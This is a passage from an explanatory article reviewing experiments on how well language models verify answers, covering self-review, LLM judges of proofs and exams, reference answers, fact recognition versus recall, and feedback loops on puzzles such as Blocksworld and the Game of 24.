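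The same paper tested whether the method needs weak panel members that make very different mistakes. On answers from Qwen3-235B, a panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored within about a point of the original panel on six benchmarks and 10 points higher on the seventh. Agreement among strong models evidently still helps predict whether an answer is right.

### Models that have already checked

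Song and colleagues found that larger base models gained more from checking their own answers, relative to the room for improvement. But the strongest models in the study by Lu and colleagues gained almost nothing. One explanation, suggested by Stav and colleagues, is that the newer models already check their work while solving the problem.

To test this, Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Only the older families still gained from self-review. A keyword count is a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. A difference this large probably reflects a real change in how the models work, but four families are too few to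 prove that checking while solving used up the gain from self-review.

Comparing models before and after reasoning training gives similar results. The training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% on average and that of Qwen3 models by 35.4%. Afterwards, both families accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-review, but they became more useful as verifiers for other families. The smaller gain is partly to be expected, since the trained models made fewer mistakes. The higher false positive rate is harder to explain this way, although the mistakes that remained after training were probably subtler.

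Repeating the process does not help for long either. Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K answers that had passed the models' own checks. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. After the first round, accuracy at two sizes rose by more than the gap had predicted, but only because the models had learned the required answer format.

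The models' answers also became less varied. The retrained 7B model was more likely than before to get at least one answer right when given a few attempts per question, but less likely when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that the model had failed to recognize that some rare answers were correct, so training on its own verdicts removed them.

Combining different ways of checking helped somewhat. When one Qwen1.5 model judged the same answers by three methods, its verdicts correlated at only 0.18 to 0.39 between methods. Keeping only answers that passed more than one method increased the gap in nearly every case. Some of a verifier's mistakes therefore depend on how the question is asked rather than on what the model knows.

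Lu and colleagues also tested whether verifier gain, which takes only one round of checking to measure, predicts the actual gain from resampling. In all 144 pairings of 12 small models, the solver kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer or the solver had made ten attempts, in which case its last answer counted. Predicted and actual gains matched much more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected if verifier gain describes resampling without a limit. The gains were averaged over all the benchmarks, so the results support using verifier gain to choose between pairs of models more than to predict the improvement on a particular task.

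### Easy rules and missing facts

The Sudoku from the theory section needed only sixteen small tests to check. Song and colleagues gave their base models 288 puzzles of that size, and also 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. These are the results for Qwen2:

| Model size | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, gap |
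|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 | 6.5% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | +0.8 |
| 72B | 8.8% | +17.0 | 41.5% | +0.3 |

On Sudoku, the largest model raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% by filtering its own answers. The other three did not improve. The largest Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.1 models also improved, but most models did not.

Having few right answers to keep only partly explains the small models' results. The 72B model's filter multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.6, and an equally good filter would have raised the 7B model from 2.1% to roughly 7%. The 7B model's verdicts must have contained almost no information, even though the rules of Sudoku completely determine whether a grid is right. Song and colleagues suggest that base models' training data contains plenty of checked math but little checked Sudoku.

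On Natural Questions, by contrast, the models answered many questions correctly, and the largest was right 41% of the time, but every gap was below one point, as Song and colleagues had predicted for recalled facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) later reported that a gap on facts does appear, but only at a certain stage of the model's exposure to them.

The tasks Lu and colleagues used divide in much the same way. Verification helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT and two sets of math problems. It helped less on general knowledge, everyday knowledge and graduate-level science, and on matrix multiplication.

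However, the puzzles were too small for the exponential growth in solving time to matter. The Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells out of 81. The 3SAT problems had at most eight variables and eight clauses, and a random assignment satisfies all eight clauses about a third of the time. The matrices were four by four, too small for Freivalds' check to save any work. So the results don't test the theory's claim about hard search problems. They fit the more modest explanation that an answer is easier to check when each part can be tested separately against something in the question.

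### Checking proofs step by step

The questions so far all have short answers that a program can mark. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on proofs instead. It used 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and similar contests, with 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of mid-2025. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps, and judged 1,080 right and 780 wrong. They also marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was sound.

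When the three models checked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher on most problems than the share they had got right when solving. Pandit and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But the comparison sets a low bar for the verifier, as results for steps from all three solvers show:

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Verdicts that match the experts |
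|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 74.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% |

The last column follows from the other two and the mix of right and wrong steps. As in the earlier example, accepting everything earns the solvers' own score, here 58.1%. To beat that number, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, manages this by rejecting 79 wrong steps and 17 right ones, while 701 wrong steps get past it. If $p$ is the share of steps that are right, then

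$$\text{verification rate} - \text{solve rate} = (1-p)(1-f) - p(1-t).$$

This can be positive even when $f$ is close to one. So a model can judge steps correctly more often than it solves them and still miss most of the errors.

The rule about earlier mistakes also affects the comparison. Suppose a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on that mistake, so the solver got 30% of the steps right. A verifier that detects the mistake and follows the rule marks steps 4 through 10 wrong and gets all ten verdicts right, while one that misses it may get only three right. Detecting one mistake therefore decides seven verdicts, and a solver has no comparable way to earn credit for seven steps at once.

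Judging whole proofs avoids both problems. Of the 200 proofs, 42 (21%) were correct in every step. GPT-5 accepted 36 of these and 10 of the 158 flawed proofs, so 78% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 41 of the correct proofs but also 65 flawed ones, so 39% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

GPT-5 was better at rejecting flawed proofs than at locating the flaw. It rejected 94% of the flawed proofs when marking step by step, but correctly identified the first wrong step in 63% of them when asked for it directly.

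The solver's strength mattered here too. All the verifiers that Pandit and colleagues compared in this way caught mistakes most easily in the proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers. This was true even when Claude Sonnet 4 was the verifier, so any bias towards its own work must have been smaller than the effect of the solver's strength. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the largest share of errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs.

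Many of the missed errors were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they were equal at one point. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

More reasoning improved verification. Pandit and colleagues combine the two acceptance columns into one score, the harmonic mean of the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, which is low if either share is low. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased this score from 61 to 75 for gpt-oss-120B and from 60 to 71 for gpt-oss-20B. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort verdicts from gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, probably because the model misses many of the same errors each time.

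Newer models have narrowed the difference between large and small verifiers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares four open models with two leading ones on human-graded competition proofs. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models had the mathematical ability to check these proofs, but didn't reliably use it when given only a general instruction to judge them.

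### Judges that see the error and still give the marks

A verifier can also find a mistake and still give the wrong verdict. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models from late 2025 and early 2026 mark 224 answers from real high-school exams. The models received a reference answer and a marking scheme for each problem, so they did not have to solve it themselves.

Even so, the best of them, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave exactly the experts' mark on only 38% of the answers and was off by two marks or more on 26%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the worst, gave the experts' mark on 26% and was off by two or more on 49%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human marks agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by two or more.

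In one answer, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$, so the later parts of the answer used the wrong function. The experts gave 2 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the substitution as a "Major Error" but gave 11 marks, on the grounds that the later work was valid given the wrong function, which also happened to have the same minimum as the right one. In another answer, it flagged an incomplete proof and a mistake in a sum, but gave 10 marks where the experts gave 5.

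The judge had found the flaws, so lack of knowledge can't explain these two marks. It disagreed with the experts about how many marks to deduct, which is partly a matter of convention, since some examiners give credit for sound work that follows from an earlier slip. Mao and colleagues reviewed 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two marks or more. The disagreement was about how severely to punish an error in 26 of them, gaps in the logic in 20, and skipped steps or unusual presentation in 18.

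The judges did better on a matching set of 224 answers written by language models in the role of students. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two marks or more on 13% of these, compared with 29% of the real students' answers. Mao and colleagues suggest that students' reasoning is less familiar to the judges, which fits with their finding that a small language model predicted the students' faulty steps less well. Most of the model-written answers also came from small models, whose mistakes tend to be easy to catch. A verifier that does well on other models' output may therefore do much worse on people's work.

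Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to verify the work before marking it raised its share of large errors from 29% to 35%. When the judges were shown two marked answers to the same problem as examples of the experts' standards, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus still matched the experts' mark on fewer than 40% of the answers.

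## Experiments on whether a verifier must already know the answer

In the experiments above, better solvers were on average better verifiers, but an average doesn't show whether a model can judge answers to a question it can't answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on individual questions. Six models from 2024 each answered 200 questions, and people graded all 1,200 responses. Five of the models also graded the responses, so the researchers could compare each judge's verdicts on a question with whether it had answered that question correctly.

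Of the 200 questions, 40 were math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. The other 160 were new questions about business and finance, which took about an hour each to create. In one of them, a company leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. The task is to find the expense for its 2023 accounts. The relevant accounting standard lets the company spread the $21,000 total evenly, which makes $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months of 2023. A verifier has to know this rule to reject a response that reports the $3,000 actually paid, because that response contains no arithmetic mistake.

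### Questions the judge got wrong

In one version of the test, the judge saw a right and a wrong response to the same question and picked the more correct one. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which judge and people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the right response comes first about half the time, $p_e$ is one half, and a $\kappa$ of 0.78 means that the judge picked the right response about 89% of the time. Converted in this way, the results are:

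| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it failed, no reference | Questions it failed, own answer as reference | Questions it failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 65% | 58% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 70% | 68% | 96% |
| Phi-4 | 84% | 46% | 46% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 61% | 57% | 82% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 66% | 57% | 51% | 78% |

Without a reference answer, every judge did worse on the questions it had failed, and Phi-4 did no better than chance (50%). The last column shows that the same judges did well on the same questions once they had a correct answer to compare with. So although the questions a judge fails are also the harder ones, and their responses might be harder for anyone to grade, this is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

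An overall score hides how much worse the judge does on questions it can't answer. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly. As a judge, it scored 89% on those questions and 65% on the rest, which averages 82%. On a harder test, where it could answer only 30% of the questions, the same two rates would average 72%. The errors also make it harder to compare older models with a new one that is better than the judge, because their answers will differ mostly on questions the judge can't answer.

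Letting the judge write its own reference answer first can make the overall score even more misleading. When GPT-4o did this, its overall score rose, with its success at judging going from 89% to 93% on questions it could answer. On questions it couldn't answer, its success fell from 65% to 58% because its reference answer was wrong.

LLM judges without a reference answer tend to err by being too lenient. Kranti and Vajjala, in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (2026), found this in three languages. Adding the reference flipped up to 85% of the verdicts.

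Not knowing the answer may also explain some apparent self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own wrong responses more often than those of other models. But a model judging its own wrong response has always failed the question itself, whereas it can answer many of the questions that other models got wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this objection to earlier studies of self-preference. The objection applies less to the regression by Jin and colleagues, which allowed for questions on which a particular verifier was unusually lenient.

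### A small judge with a good answer key

In the other version of the test, the judge saw one response and had to call it correct or incorrect. The table gives $\kappa$ over all questions:

| Judge | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

With human references, the small Qwen model agreed with people more than GPT-4o did when it used its own references. This is the paper's best-known result, but it holds for only one of the two tasks. When the judges chose between two responses, the F1 score, another measure of agreement, was 0.85 for Qwen with human references and 0.86 for GPT-4o with its own.

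The set-up also favours judges that have the human references. The people who graded the responses had the same references in front of them, with instructions to grade as if the reference were right. A judge with that reference is therefore marking from the same key. The effect is probably modest here, since the experts chose questions with unambiguous answers and checked each reference at least twice. (Checking didn't remove every slip. One published reference puts the value of some collateral at $550,744,248.99 where the question says $550,750,000, though the final answer of 34.53% is the same either way.)

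Some of the $\kappa$ values are the opposite of what one would expect. On single responses with a human reference, GPT-4o's $\kappa$ was 0.59 on questions it could answer and 0.81 on those it couldn't. This is probably because $\kappa$ depends on the mix of right and wrong responses. If half the responses are right and the judge agrees with people on 90% of them, $\kappa$ is 0.80. If 90% of the responses are right and the judge accepts 90%, the same level of agreement gives a $\kappa$ of only 0.44, because more of the agreement could be chance. The F1 scores for the two groups of questions were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.84.

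A verifier with a reference answer still needs some ability to use it. Krumdick and colleagues also tried programs that pick whichever response shares more words with the human reference. The best of these had a $\kappa$ of 0.28 on pairs, far below all five models given the same reference. The lease example suggests that this is because a response can repeat nearly every word of the reference and still end with the wrong figure.

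References written by GPT-4o worked about as well as human ones when people had confirmed that they were correct. Wrong references made judges reject many right responses, and in some cases did more harm than unrelated references. Of the 40 references by GPT-4 that MT-Bench supplied for these questions, 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and concluded that the three points lie on a line, so a judge that followed this reference would reject every correct answer.

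A judge sometimes overrules the reference. Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reference that swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, two American ways of saving for old age. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct response. But a developer who supplies a reference usually wants the judge to follow it, and a judge that overrules wrong references may overrule right ones too. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that judges' scores become unreliable when the reference conflicts with what the model has learned. The judge's own knowledge therefore still matters when it has a reference, particularly if that knowledge is mistaken.

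References can also be incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, used factual questions with lists of accepted answers. Two people looked up the facts behind 400 answers without seeing those lists. Their checks suggested that about 30% of the answers marked wrong by the reference-based labels were correct, while only about 4% of those marked right were incorrect. On a sample of 26 correct answers that the labels had marked wrong, judges given only the list gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, while a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong.

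A reference answer can be used to grade every model later tested on the question, while a label covers only one response. A reference can also get around the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for judges no more accurate than the model they judge, because a weak judge with a correct reference answer can be much more accurate at judging than the model is at solving.

### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

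The results so far suggest that a judge must either be able to answer the question or have a correct answer to compare with. *The Future of Facts* complicates this for simple facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught language models invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Inventing the facts let them control exactly how often a model was exposed to each one.

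There were 150 such facts, each stated in ten differently worded sentences. The researchers trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked the models a recall question (what cures the disease?) and two recognition questions, one proposing the right cure and one a wrong cure. None of these questions appeared in the training data.

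Every model learned to recognize the right cure before it could recall it. For part of the training, a model could tell right cures from wrong ones well above chance but almost never named the right one unaided. Recall usually caught up with more training, although it never fully did in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, fell steadily throughout and did not show when either ability appeared.

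Recognition also lasted longer than recall. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and then levelled off. It levelled off higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

The researchers then changed some facts by replacing the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and continuing training. When asked to recall the answer, the models gave the new one. When asked to check an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. None of the training sentences marked the old answer as wrong, and real news often leaves this out too. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may not mention that the previous one no longer holds the job.

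Familiarity would explain all of this, because a model that has often seen two names together may accept the pair before it can produce one name from the other. If recognition works this way, it is a weak kind of knowledge, since an outdated answer is just as familiar as a current one.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The experiments with invented facts suggest that a model can neither recall nor recognize a fact it has seen too few times, can recognize but not recall it after more exposure, and can do both after still more.

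Nobody outside the companies can count how often a fact appears in a leading model's training data, so the researchers used topics that get different amounts of coverage. They asked models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families about S&P 500 closing prices, NBA game scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers between 2002 and 2024. Prices get the most coverage and lottery numbers the least, and recent events get more than old ones.

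The models went through the regimes in the expected order. Older events mostly fell into the first two regimes and recent events into the third, and the better-covered topics reached the third regime earlier. Lottery numbers did not fully reach it in any year. But the topics differ in more than coverage. A lottery draw has six numbers, which may be harder to recall than one price even with equal exposure. Comparisons between years within a topic are less affected by such differences.

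Basketball games from around 2013 illustrate the middle regime. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of about half of them. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose two friends disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to confirm their version. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only the right version 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4%, both 10%, and neither 18%. Checking both versions is far more useful than asking the model for the score directly.

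More reasoning left recall and overall recognition about the same, as one would expect if a fact contains nothing to test. It did change the mix of mistakes, because the GPT-5.4 models accepted more statements, both right and wrong. Smaller versions of the models lost more recall than recognition, and the recognition they kept was mainly a tendency to accept right statements rather than an ability to reject wrong ones. The smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, declined to answer most recall questions on the less-covered topics but was less cautious when checking answers. This means a model may confirm a wrong answer to a question it would decline to answer.

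Checking answers with a second model helps somewhat, but less than that model's accuracy suggests. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time on share prices, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as would be expected by chance.

### One fact and three false candidates

How good a verifier looks depends on the wrong answers it has to reject. *The Future of Facts* notes that "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. An outdated answer can be harder still. Take the capital of Brazil, which is Brasília:

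| Proposed capital | Knowledge that is enough to reject it |
|---|---|
| Banana | A capital is a city |
| London | London is in England |
| Rio de Janeiro | Brazil moved its capital from Rio to Brasília in 1960 |

Suppose a verifier checks answers to "What is the capital of Brazil?" and accepts any large Brazilian city. It accepts Brasília, so its true positive rate is 100%. If the false candidates are all like "Banana" or "London", it rejects every one and its balanced accuracy is 100%, even though it cannot distinguish the capital from other large Brazilian cities. If the false candidate is always Rio, it accepts that too, and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

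The models' answers about pop music show a milder form of this. The researchers asked whether a given song had held a given place on the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American chart. Some false candidates were other songs from the top ten. Others had held that same place a few weeks earlier or later, and the models rejected these less often, least of all when they came from the week immediately before or after. A song that had never charted would presumably have been easier to reject than either kind.

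This largely reconciles the two papers. The wrong responses that Krumdick and colleagues used came from models trying to answer finance questions, so many of them were probably plausible errors, like "Rio", rather than obvious ones, like "Banana". Even then, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 picked the right response 65% and 70% of the time on questions they had failed, which suggests a limited ability to recognize answers they could not produce.

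The finance questions also need several facts and a calculation. If a response depends on four facts, and a verifier judges each of them correctly 88% of the time, it judges all four correctly only 60% of the time, assuming that its mistakes are independent. One misjudged fact can be enough to reverse the verdict. Recognition also fails for facts in the first regime, which a model has had little exposure to, so a verifier still needs some knowledge, even though it can work with less than a solver needs.

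Self-critique is the hardest case for a verifier, because the wrong answers a model has to judge are ones it found plausible. A model that thinks Rio is the capital of Brazil will have to judge "Rio", not an obviously wrong answer like "Banana". The researchers supplied the wrong basketball scores that GPT-5.4 rejected, so its 88% success rate may not carry over to wrong scores it produces itself. Song and colleagues found near-zero gaps when models filtered their own answers to factual questions, and that result is probably a better guide to self-critique.

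### Marking law exams

In law, an examiner has to judge an argument as well as a result. A German law exam describes a case and asks for a written solution, in which the candidate must name the governing rule, define its elements, apply each to the facts and draw a conclusion. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had twelve AI systems write such solutions and used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the main judge. The judge received an expert's reference solution and ten marking criteria worth 100 points in total, and converted its point score to the German scale of 0 to 18.

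To test the judge, reviewers marked 45 solutions to new cases without knowing who had written them, and each solution got three reviews. A third of the solutions came from people working alone, a third from people working with AI and a third from AI alone. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the human marks, and a $\kappa$ of 0.60.

The researchers also tested whether a model could replace one of the reviewers, meaning that its marks would differ from the other reviewers' marks no more than a person's would. Two of the six models tested as judges passed on human-written solutions, which is a strong result for such open-ended work. But this result doesn't cover model-written solutions, which were most of what the judge had to mark in the benchmark. The human-marked sample included only 15 of these, so any estimate for them would be rough.

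GPT-5.4-mini also graded solutions that were much better than its own. On 581 published exam cases, it passed 46% of its own solutions and 83% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The reference solution probably makes this possible, as with the small Qwen judge on the finance questions. The six judges produced stable rankings of the systems, so the result doesn't depend on any one judge, although they could share a bias.

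In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues compared an LLM judge with real examiners and reached a more negative conclusion. They gave three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes about public contracts. The exam has a knowledge test of 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part in which candidates have two hours to analyse a case.

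The models did reasonably well on the knowledge test, but none passed the written part. Each question on the knowledge test offers three options, so guessing earns about a third of the marks. In the written part, the models made up facts, cited the wrong provisions and argued poorly. The LLM judge often disagreed with the official examining committee about these answers. The researchers had prepared their systems on five past exams, where the scores had looked satisfactory.

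This evidence is realistic because the committee marked the papers under the rules of an actual exam, but it is limited. The written part has a single case, so the comparison uses only a handful of papers, and the models are from the first half of 2025. The German study has better judges and more papers, but its reviewers were marking for research, and their marks affected no one's career.

### When the human markers disagree

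All these studies treat human verdicts as the standard, but people disagree too. For the finance and math questions, all three graders gave the same verdict on only 54% of the responses. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 164 responses on which the graders had no majority or mostly answered "Not sure". That was reasonable, since nobody can say whether a judge is right about them, but the published agreement therefore covers only the clearer cases, while a judge in actual use has to handle the unclear ones too.

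Disagreement is worse in law. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld (2024), in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. On a scale of 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass, the highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average. Only 42% of the marks were within one point of the exam's average. Two graders would typically disagree by less than 6.47 points, because that gap is between the most extreme of 23 marks. If the marks follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.7 points, and two graders picked at random would differ by about 1.9 points on average.

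Noise of that size lowers the score that even a perfect judge can get. Suppose the true quality of the solutions has a standard deviation of 3 points, and each grader adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.7. A judge that always gave the true mark would have a correlation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{3^2+1.7^2}} \approx 0.87$$

with a single grader. With the average of three graders, the error variance falls to a third and the correlation rises to 0.95. So a correlation of 0.76 leaves some room for improvement, but less than it seems if the comparison is with individual marks.

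It is therefore fairer to compare the judge with the spread of human marks, as Nagl and colleagues do, than to ask it to reproduce one grader's mark. But this comparison still measures only whether the judge's marks are consistent with the graders' marks. If all the graders overlook the same flaw, a judge that finds it will look worse than one that also misses it. A judge can also pass because the graders are so inconsistent, which is less reassuring for a candidate near the pass mark.

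The Polish study has the opposite problem. The committee's mark decides a candidate's result, so an LLM judge that departs from it is wrong for the purposes of the exam. But no second committee marked the same papers, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the LLM judge and how much would have arisen between two groups of lawyers.

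## Experiments that give the verifier outside evidence

Besides reference answers, outside evidence includes search results, program runs and proof checkers. Such evidence can supply information that the solver lacks, as the court records did in the Varghese case. It can make the verifier's errors independent of the solver's, since a calculator doesn't repeat a model's arithmetic mistakes. It can also guarantee that every accepted answer meets a specification, as a program does when it tests all the rows, columns and blocks of a Sudoku. Few tools do all three. The Sudoku program adds no information beyond the puzzle, and a web page that may contain the missing fact doesn't guarantee anything about the answer.

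### Propose, check and try again

Most experiments with outside evidence use a loop. In the Game of 24, for example, the solver must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, the loop might run like this:

1. The model proposes 1 + 1 + 4 + 6.
2. A program works out the sum and rejects it.
3. The model receives the puzzle again, along with its failed answer and the feedback that 1 + 1 + 4 + 6 is 12, not 24.
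4. The model proposes 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. The program accepts, and the loop stops.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran this loop for up to 15 rounds with GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four kinds of puzzle. Besides the Game of 24, they used graph colouring, where the solver colours each point in a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the solver plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the actions renamed "attack", "feast", "succumb" and "overcome".

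Either GPT-4 checked its own answers or a sound verifier did: an arithmetic library for the Game of 24, a short script that looks at every connection in the network, or VAL, a program that simulates a plan step by step. The researchers also varied how much feedback GPT-4 received:

| Set-up | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
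| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program reports only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program lists every error | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Same question again, up to 15 answers | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Same question again, up to 25 answers | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

In the two "same question again" rows, GPT-4 got the original prompt each time, with no feedback on its earlier answers. The program stopped the loop if an answer was correct. This setup kept most of the benefit of the sound verifier. Voting among 15 answers without a verifier barely helped, so extra answers alone don't explain the gains.

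GPT-4 was a very poor verifier of graph colourings, although checking one takes no knowledge beyond the problem itself. It accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings (4.2%) and 25 of 382 wrong ones (6.5%), so it was slightly more likely to accept a wrong colouring than a correct one. On Blocksworld it accepted about 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones, and self-critique did help there.

### What detailed feedback adds

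On three of the four kinds of puzzle, any advantage of detailed feedback over just saying "wrong" or repeating the question was small enough to be chance with 100 problems. Repeating the question also uses fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failed attempt.

Blocksworld is the exception. When VAL reported the first error, GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems, compared with 68% when it got the same question up to 15 times. That difference is too large to be chance. The same kind of feedback from VAL didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, which suggests that the value of a critique depends on whether the solver can act on it. GPT-4 could presumably use feedback that a block had another on top of it, but not feedback that the action "succumb" requires "pain".

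Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) concluded in the first version of their paper, which included only the disguised Blocksworld, that the content of the critique doesn't matter. In the published version, they make the weaker claim that re-asking keeps most of the benefit, which fits the fuller results better.

A sound verifier also can't find answers that the solver never gives. For a verifier that makes no mistakes, the resampling formula from the theory section reduces to

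$$1-(1-p)^n$$

for $n$ attempts by a solver with average accuracy $p$, and this is an upper limit if some problems are harder than others. For the Game of 24, $p = 0.05$ and $n = 15$ give 54%, but GPT-4 reached only 28%. For graph colouring the limit is 93%, and it reached 40%. GPT-4 must have had almost no chance on many of these problems.

In other experiments too, the verdict itself helped more than the details. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had three rounds to produce graphs that met a list of constraints. Average quality was 0.749 without verification and 0.795 when a program reported only pass or fail. Naming the type of constraint raised it to 0.802, and stating each exact violation raised it to 0.810. The pass-or-fail verdict alone therefore accounted for three-quarters of the gain.

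Models differ widely in how well they use feedback, even when it is perfect. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count or certain words in certain positions. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had eight revisions to fix them. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%.

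Neither model size nor the quality of the first draft explains all of this. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B reached only 56.0%. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both started from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama met the length requirements in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. Failing models often returned an earlier draft word for word. One of them, Qwen3 30B-A3B, typically left the word count unchanged when the feedback was to cut up to ten words or add up to twenty.

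### Later models on the same puzzles

A reply from Google DeepMind suggests that GPT-4's poor self-critique was partly due to its instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own Blocksworld plans. For each action, the model had to look up the conditions, decide whether they held, and write out the resulting state. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when each verdict was a majority vote of five. It reached 91.5% when a sound validator replaced the model's own verdicts.

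The gain depended almost entirely on the step-by-step procedure. On a larger set of problems, where first answers were about 56% correct, ten rounds of self-critique raised accuracy to 79.5%. Without the rules of Blocksworld in the critique prompt, accuracy was 74.4%. Removing the numbered steps as well lowered it to 64.0%, and without the instruction to verify each action it was 57.5%, hardly better than no critique.

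These results support the theory's claim that a quick check helps only if the verifier carries it out. Blocksworld suits this procedure because the rules specify exactly what to check at each step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also did better on Blocksworld, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not.

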